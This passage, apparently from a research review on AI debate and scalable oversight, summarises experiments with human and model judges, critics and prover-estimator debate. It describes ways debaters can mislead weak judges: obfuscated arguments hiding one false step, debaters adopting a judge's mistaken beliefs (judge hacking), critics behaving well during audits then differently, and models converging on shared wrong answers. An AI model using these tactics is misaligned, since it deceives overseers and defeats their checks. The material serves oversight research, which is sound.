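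The answer key is another reason for caution. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements using sources such as NASA, and no subject experts checked them. For example, a participant who denies that anyone has 3D-printed human organs is marked wrong, though it is debatable how much printed tissue makes an organ.

### Panels and votes

If single judges are only slightly better than chance, a panel might do better. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, and took the majority answer from each. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest any of their methods reached with human judges.

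These people had already given their answers in the other experiments, so the vote is not separate evidence that debate works. Its result mostly follows from arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.586, the overall accuracy of debate readers, this gives 63%, almost exactly what the majority vote achieved. Under the same formula, panels do worse than individuals when *p* is below one half, so a majority vote exaggerates a shift from just below 50% to just above it. The 216 people gained 13 points individually, while their groups gained 19. Weighting by confidence changed the final score by two groups out of 72, too few to show that the weighting helps.

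Stated confidence gives some indication of whether a judge is right. Among people who had read a debate, either in the main experiment or before a discussion, those at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time. This is useful if an overseer can set the uncertain cases aside, but it leaves many cases undecided.

Discussing the debate with each other made participants more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Consultancy had a similar effect, raising confidence from 57.4% to 73.4% as accuracy fell slightly.

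### Model judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges. The models usually knew the facts already, so in some tests the researchers used a prompt to assign each one a general belief, which was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Assigned beliefs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
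| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

When the models were not assigned a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Reading the debate reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

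The averages for assigned beliefs combine changes in opposite directions. Among judges that started with the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate after a debate, with GPT-5.2 falling from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned point of view and also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to the wrong answer may be failing to weigh the arguments, or it may be following the first instruction.

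Rahman and colleagues got better results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants, and with these personas it judged 78.5% of the debated claims correctly. Without a persona it judged 69.8% correctly, close to the human judges' 70.1%. They also tested model judges on claims about climate change. Their debaters had sources to cite, which may partly explain why their results were better. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks and less when the judge has to give up a belief, which would also fit the results with stories.

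Increasing panels of model judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on one answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether they were right or not. In panels of seven copies, minority judges abandoned right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

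### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Debate can correct a mistaken judge only if the true side has some advantage in persuasion. Khan and colleagues found such an advantage in the story debates, where models argued more persuasively for right answers. But a model that defends a right answer usually also "believes" it, meaning it would give that answer if asked, so the model's success could be due to the answer being right or to the model believing it.

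Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, isolated the effect of debaters' beliefs by using questions with no right answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each and again with different wording, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its position after the rewording. The models then debated both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their original position.

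Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's existing leanings could also explain it. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were arguing or how, so it apparently favored one side from the start. If models trained in similar ways share many of these leanings, a debater arguing for its own position will often win because the judge already favored that position.

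A comparison of single arguments points the same way. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, without knowing which one matched the debater's position. For all four debater models, it rated the arguments *against* the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. So better writing probably doesn't explain why the models won with their own views. The study offers only weak evidence that sincerity gives a debater an advantage, and it can't show that truth does, because its questions have no true answers.

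It also reports debates in which the models could choose which side to defend. When they first read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with theirs, they often dropped their own position and took the judge's. Without the description, they rarely switched. A debater that can pick its side and knows what its judge wrongly believes could therefore argue for that belief.

In the two experiments with human judges, the researchers prevented this by assigning the sides, and Carro and colleagues also hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters. Telling the debaters about the judge does not seem to do harm when the sides are fixed. Rahman's model judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. But these debaters had not been trained to win, and training could teach them to exploit a judge's beliefs, which is a form of judge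 hacking.

### Judges who can look things up

The instructions in the technology experiment forbade outside sources, so participants could check the debaters' claims only against their own memory and what the other side said. Rahman's judges also had citations. Both results hold even if the arguments don't describe how the model reached its own view, because the judges were deciding facts about the world and the experimenters had assigned each model its position.

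Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants stated a probability for each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

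The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, those without it were right 74% of the time, and copying GPT-4's answers would have given 75%. Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. One participant explained that the AI had to be correct because no information had specifically contradicted its answer.

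Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Part of it may be reasonable, since some extra confidence is justified when a source is usually right and a search turns up nothing against it. But these searches were too weak to find the errors. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment cannot show whether the searches were biased or merely poor.

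An earlier experiment by the same group came closer to debate. Its 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw one argument for each answer. Recchia and colleagues compare this to double consultancy, in which the judge hears an advocate for each side but the advocates never reply to each other. Participants who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone.

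Their reanalysis of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues fits with this, because the participants who did best on factual questions had not talked to the model at all. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. So their doubts apply much more to the earlier gains on factual questions than to those on stories.

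None of these experiments tested a debate with several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about stronger methods. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, studies debate itself.

In the technology debates too, participants would have done far better by copying an answer from any of the five larger models that served as judges. Those models were right between 85% and 93% of the time before reading anything, whereas only 57.6% of people were right after a debate. Copying stops working once the model has a reason to mislead the person asking, which is the situation debate is supposed to handle. In these experiments, though, the models defended falsehoods only because the experimenters had told them to.

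## Critics that point out errors to a weaker judge

A judge who has all the relevant text can still miss a mistake in it. The simplest exchange that might help consists of an answer, a criticism and a verdict. The critic points to the mistake without revealing any hidden evidence.

### Critiques of summaries and programs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written criticisms of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Participants then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

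With this help, people listed about 50% more flaws, but they might have been accepting bad criticisms. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, then check the participants' criticisms. Participants found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without. The writers considered a similar share of the criticisms valid with help (71%) and without (73%), and the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

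A critic can only help with flaws it states. Saunders and colleagues also asked their models whether a summary contained any flaw, and compared how well they detected flaws with how well they stated them. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But the gap between detecting flaws and stating them did not clearly shrink as models grew. The researchers conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as criticism.

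*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to criticize computer programs rather than summaries. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. Evaluators can prefer a criticism that is wrong, but the models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve code.

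The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to make mistakes she would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, which suggests that they filtered out some of the critic's mistakes.

### Debate compared with the judge alone

Finding more flaws is useful only if it leads to better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues measured verdicts on nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. It compared much less favourably with the judge's unaided answers on questions without a hidden text, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge.

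The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate. So did Gemini Pro 1.5, which had no stronger model to learn from because it was judging debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues consider the last two judges the most informative, since they were weaker than the debaters but still fairly capable. They conclude that debate has a small advantage at best on these questions. They suspect this is partly because the models were trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates.

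Debate did help judges catch wrong answers. In open debate, one debater picks which answer to defend. When it picked a wrong one, judges noticed far more often than when a lone consultant did the same. They did somewhat worse than with a consultant when the debater picked the right answer. On questions without a hidden text, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was about the same.

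A critic that must object to every answer, right or wrong, can help the judge only through the content of its objections. If the critic may also agree, the judge also learns from whether it agrees or objects, even if the judge cannot follow its reasons.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues gave the critic this choice. They used 976 programming competition problems, with hidden tests that check whether a program is correct, and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another, then produce a new grid exactly.

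The proposer solves the problem, and the critic agrees or disagrees. Both then write two rounds of further arguments, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution. Consultancy has no critic, and in a third condition the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The judge always has all the material that the debaters have, but in every pairing it is worse than they are at solving the problems.

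Between 60% and 74% of the debaters' solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would have reached that accuracy without detecting any errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts *a* correct and *b* wrong solutions, and rejects *c* correct and *d* wrong ones. The F1 score for correct solutions is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), and the score for wrong solutions is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*). Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

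The numbers in this example are invented. A judge grades 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, first without and then with a critique.

| Invented example | Correct, accepted (*a*) | Wrong, accepted (*b*) | Correct, rejected (*c*) | Wrong, rejected (*d*) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Before the critique | 66 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 76% | 0.65 |
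| After the critique | 66 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 86% | 0.82 |

Before the critique, the F1 score is 132/156, or 0.85, for correct solutions and 20/44, or 0.45, for wrong ones. Their average, the macro-F1, is 0.65. After the critique, the scores are 132/146 and 40/54, which average 0.82. The critique corrects ten verdicts, which raises accuracy by 0.10 but macro-F1 by 0.17. Gains in macro-F1 can therefore look larger than the number of corrected verdicts suggests.

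The table below gives the results for the five pairings of debaters and judge. The accuracies are calculated from the published error rates. The critic column shows how often the critic was right to agree or disagree.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Judge sees answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own choice | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% | +14.0 |
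| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.1% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. Measuring accuracy instead splits the pairings the same way, so the result is not due to the choice of macro-F1.

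The three pairings that gained from debate over consultancy did so mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. These false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and about 33% after debate. If a developer used these verdicts as training rewards, each false acceptance would reward the model for a faulty solution.

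With Opus 4.5 as the judge, much of the benefit came from the critic agreeing with correct solutions rather than pointing out errors. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solutions, it rejected many correct ones that it could not have found itself. Reading the critic's opening made it accept correct solutions 33.3 percentage points more often, and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

### How much depends on the judge and its instructions

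The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the prompt. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the program independently, and the judge sometimes reported failures that didn't exist as a result. It rejected one correct program because of a bug that the preceding line of code already prevented, even though the proposer and the critic had both described the program accurately.

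With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, and the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. They did not repeat the logic tests with the simpler prompt, so the gains on those tests could be inflated too.

They also used Qwen3.5-122B, the debating model, as the judge. The advantage fell to 3.3 points with the original prompt. With the simpler prompt it fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.121). The score after a debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 in all these tests. The advantage shrank because the judge did better without help, which fits Kenton and colleagues' weak results when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

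The judge benefited from a single independent check of the solution, but further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. For the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without those rounds in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving them out cut the estimated cost of a Gemini debate from $0.49 to $0.13 per puzzle. On code, consultancy still did worse than debate after adding a second consultant that solved the problem separately and defended its own solution.

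These models weren't trained to debate, though, and might learn to use the later rounds better with practice. Elasky and colleagues limit their claim to exchanges used for grading.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that criticism helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of simply trusting it.

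Checking a solution is usually easier than producing one, and every debater model in the study was better at checking than at solving. That was not enough to meet the first condition and make a model a useful critic, because its judge might be just as good at checking. In the two pairings that did not gain, the critic had little or no advantage over its judge in macro-F1: the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better.

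One programming problem illustrates the second condition. It asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The total cannot be less than 2*n* − 1, which is the sum when every other node hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program only ruled out totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge ran the program on the sample inputs and an easy case, then accepted it.

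In the debate, the critic brought up the lower bound. The judge rederived it and then tried an input that neither debater had used. With three nodes, the total must be at least 5, but the program accepted a smaller total, so the judge rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for this case and printed the right result. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

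In these tasks, the judge can check a criticism against the program or the example grids. A counterexample is right or wrong regardless of how the critic found it, so the result does not require the critic to describe its own computation accurately.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and label whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program or constructing a test. The table shows how often the judge had done so when its verdict was correct.

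| Debaters → judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge and the smaller Qwen judge did less checking when they had a critic. Nobody compared the labels with human readings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors would have to be very uneven between the conditions with and without a critic to produce such large differences.

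The evidence for the two conditions is still limited. Both held for three pairings and both failed for the other two, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one holds. The gpt-oss judge checked far less in debates than in consultancies, yet its score hardly changed. The larger Qwen judge almost always checked, even when it saw only the solution, and was still wrong 21.7% of the time. A judge's accuracy depends on what it checks as well as how often. On the logic puzzles, judges often tested a wrong solution only against the proposer's own account of the rule.

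The accuracies could also be explained more simply, by judges ignoring the arguments and copying the critic's choice. For all three pairings that gained, the judge's accuracy after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so copying would have worked about as well. The transcripts show judges doing their own tests, but they don't show how often a judge would have resisted a critic that was wrong.

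Critics were wrong fairly often. They endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to a correct one in only 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic cases, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming cases. At the highest rate, they objected to about one in six correct programs. Elasky and colleagues think the difference arises because a false rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the examples, whereas a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who isn't running it. One critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

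### A test to run before using a critic

The two conditions can be tested in advance. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small sample of the intended task, and using debate only where it has one. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect solutions of the kind that will need checking, both correct and wrong, and establish which are which by a reliable method.
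2. Have the judge grade them without help, and calculate its macro-F1.
3. Have the critic grade the same solutions. If it isn't clearly better than the judge, stop here.
4. Show the judge the solutions with the critic's comments. Its score should rise, and its reasoning should contain tests of its own.
5. Replace some of the comments with false ones, including invented faults in correct solutions and praise for wrong ones. A judge who checks will reject many of them, and a judge who copies the critic will follow them.

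The fifth step goes beyond what Elasky and colleagues did. It is needed because, when the critic is usually right, a judge who copies the critic's answers gets the same score as one who checks them.

These experiments need fairly large samples. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pair's gain ran from 6.1 to 22.7 points. Even with nearly 1,000 programming problems, a gain of 3 points could have gone undetected.

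The labels also have to be right. Elasky and colleagues first tried BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and debate seemed to make the judge much worse. After a debate, it accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. They traced the problem to the tasks. An automated review flagged faults in 646 of them, such as ambiguous instructions and tests that no correct program could pass. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, which counted as an error because the programs failed the test.

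This also limits where the test is useful. An auditor can run it on programs and puzzles because somebody can establish the right answer. A research plan or an essay may have no right answer, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result carries over to such work.

### Whether this is still a debate

One objection to the experiment is that it tests a grader with an assistant, not an adversarial debate. The instructions call the exchange a collaborative review. The critic wins by agreeing with a correct solution and loses by missing a wrong one, and both debaters can win together. Unlike in the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, neither debater has a reason to deceive the judge, so the results cannot show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

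Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial. They defend it as a fairer comparison because no model has to argue against its own view and the only difference between the conditions is the critic. They also want critics to object selectively, because a critic that must always object will sometimes have to invent a fault. They wanted to find out whether a critic helps a weak judge grade a stronger model's work more accurately, which debate would have to do before anyone could use it for training. They hope to train models on both this game and the zero-sum version.

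The reply justifies the experiment, but the objection still limits what it shows. The results support using a critic that tries to be right, but not relying on one that would benefit from getting a wrong solution accepted. Such a critic could also behave well during the auditor's test and differently afterwards. The models in each pairing also came from the same family, so they may tend to miss the same errors. A critic from another developer might find those errors, but the experiment did not include one.

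### Larger gaps and cooperative models

A critic helped more when the judge was weaker than the critic, but oversight doesn't necessarily get easier as the gap between models and their judges grows. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a game called wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in Elo rating, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

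The two findings are compatible because a weak judge has more to gain from a good critic but may still succeed less often than a strong judge.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to make the judge's task easier by having the models work through their disagreement first. Two different models answer a question separately. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step where their answers diverge. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree, for at most five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

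The questions came from three collections of expert-level problems. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right at the start, so choosing between their answers at random would be right half the time. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which are much weaker than the models they judged. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
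|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges who read a debate did no better than picking between the two answers at random. Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of them. The advantage depended heavily on which models were paired. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperation did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments, and considerably worse than taking Claude's first answer. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 did slightly better together than Kimi K2 did alone.

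The judge contributed very little to these results. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether that answer was correct. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debate did about 3 points better than cooperation. They suggest that a capable judge can learn something from opposing arguments that is lost once the models agree.

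Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are broadly honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the same wrong answer. A judge who accepts nearly every shared answer would rarely catch these errors, whether the models agreed by mistake or on purpose.

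## Long arguments whose error nobody can find

A critic that finds a bug can point to the faulty line, and the judge only has to check that line. But in a long argument, an opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step is false. This obfuscated-arguments problem is the most serious theoretical objection to debate, because the 2018 proposal relies on the opponent to find the flaw. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how debate might help to show that a very advanced system is safe, and lists a solution to this problem among the parts still needed.

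### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe debates between people over physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They wanted attentive judges who could not solve the problems themselves, so they accepted only people who answered five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

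At first, dishonest debaters succeeded by being evasive and using ambiguous wording, so the researchers tightened the rules. Debaters had to break their answers into explicit claims, and the next round focused on one of those claims. To keep a debater from later changing what a statement meant, the opponent could question one of that debater's teammates who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

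Under the new rules, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument whose error the honest debater could not find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Their evidence is a set of worked examples rather than a count of debates won and lost.

They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim *F*. It picks some statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

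1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them must be false, but anyone who doesn't know whether *A* is true cannot tell which. The debater can then defend each statement in the same way, using new statements in place of *A*. Each round doubles the number of steps, so after seven rounds there are 128, and exactly one of them is false.

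### One false step in a hundred

The conclusion of a 100-step argument may hold only if every step is true. If one step is false and neither debater knows which, a judge who checks a single step at random still has a 99% chance of finding it correct, compared with 100% for a sound argument.

She therefore learns very little from her check. Suppose she initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After she checks *k* different steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound is 100/(200 − *k*).

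| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 95 | 95.2% |

To be 95% sure of finding the error, the judge has to check 95 of the 100 steps, so the debate saves her little work. If she instead checks only one step and picks the winner based on it, the dishonest author wins 99% of the time, and training on her verdicts would reward the false argument.

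The opponent's testimony doesn't help the judge either. An honest opponent of the flawed argument can only say that some step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. A dishonest opponent of a sound argument can say the same. If the judge asks about a particular step, she hears in both cases that one debater is certain it is correct and the other is 99% sure.

Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments came close to this. Two of their examples had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument laid out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

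A judge can't identify a dishonest argument by showing that it differs from how the debater reached its answer, because honest arguments often differ in the same way. Honest experts often reach an answer by intuition from many similar problems, and then have to construct a much longer argument for a layperson.

The opponent's failure to name a false step would be evidence that the argument is sound if the judge knew that the opponent could have found any false step that existed. A model making a sound argument has to convince the judge that its opponent could have done so, but it may have only the same kind of intuition to support that claim.

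### Knowing that a number has factors without finding them

In arithmetic, a test can detect an error without locating it. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, which proves that 91 is not prime but does not show that its factors are 7 and 13.

Anyone can find the factors of 91 by trial. For the product of two very large random primes, a refined version of this test, called Miller–Rabin, still quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. A debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the range from 2 to its square root into 100 intervals, and assert that each interval contains no factor. Exactly one assertion is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the intervals. The opponent can run the test and be sure that an assertion is false, but it cannot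 tell which one. If it could do that reliably, it could repeat the process inside the chosen interval until it had factored the number.

In the 2018 example of counting primes, the opponent could always identify the half with the wrong count because the theory assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but doubt that it would defeat a real debate. In their example, the honest debater offers a proof that the primality test works. It could explain to the judge that checking this proof is far easier than factoring, so if nobody finds an error, that counts in the proof's favour. The physics debaters had no such explanation.

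### Prover-estimator debate

One way around the problem is to have debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the debaters must then spell out the full argument in a form people can judge and can no longer focus on a small part of it.

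Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in 2025, keeps the zooming and gives the opponent an easier job. The opponent, called the estimator, doesn't have to find the false step. It only has to give reasonable probabilities. The 2026 version works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
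2. The prover declares this probability too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into a few subclaims, from which an agreed rule derives the answer.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the rule turns it into an answer. On average, this shows whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its earlier one. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
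5. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses according to the difference between the verdict and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so catching the estimator in a mistake in a late round earns the prover more than it lost in all the earlier ones. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator initially gives the prover's answer a higher probability.

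In the 100-step example, the estimator can consistently assign the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step a probability of 99%, by treating exactly one step as false and each step as equally likely to be the false one. Suppose the prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if the step is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so a prover that cannot locate its own error does not profit, on average, from hiding it.

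### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in its argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

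Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim fails only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) are wrong. An error rate of 1/4 among these studies can therefore make the claim certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4.

If both conditions hold and the debate has *d* levels, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator limits the average reward to at most *a*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *a* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can earn at most about 80% of what an honest one can, so it does best by answering correctly.

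The limit on dishonest provers holds even when their arguments are unstable and nobody can tell whether the subclaims are true. The judge only has to check the last claim against what she knows, and the arguments don't have to describe how the prover found its answer. However, the protocol does not correct systematic errors in her judgements.

The theorem's guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, so a prover would have to spread 100 steps over several rounds, with only a few subclaims in each. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. Three researchers found and corrected an error in how the paper's first version defined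 stability, then joined as authors.

The two models must also have similar abilities. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the first version, and one of its readers asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. He thinks that using similar models, and letting the estimator read the prover's thoughts or context, should prevent this.

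### Sound arguments that depend on every step

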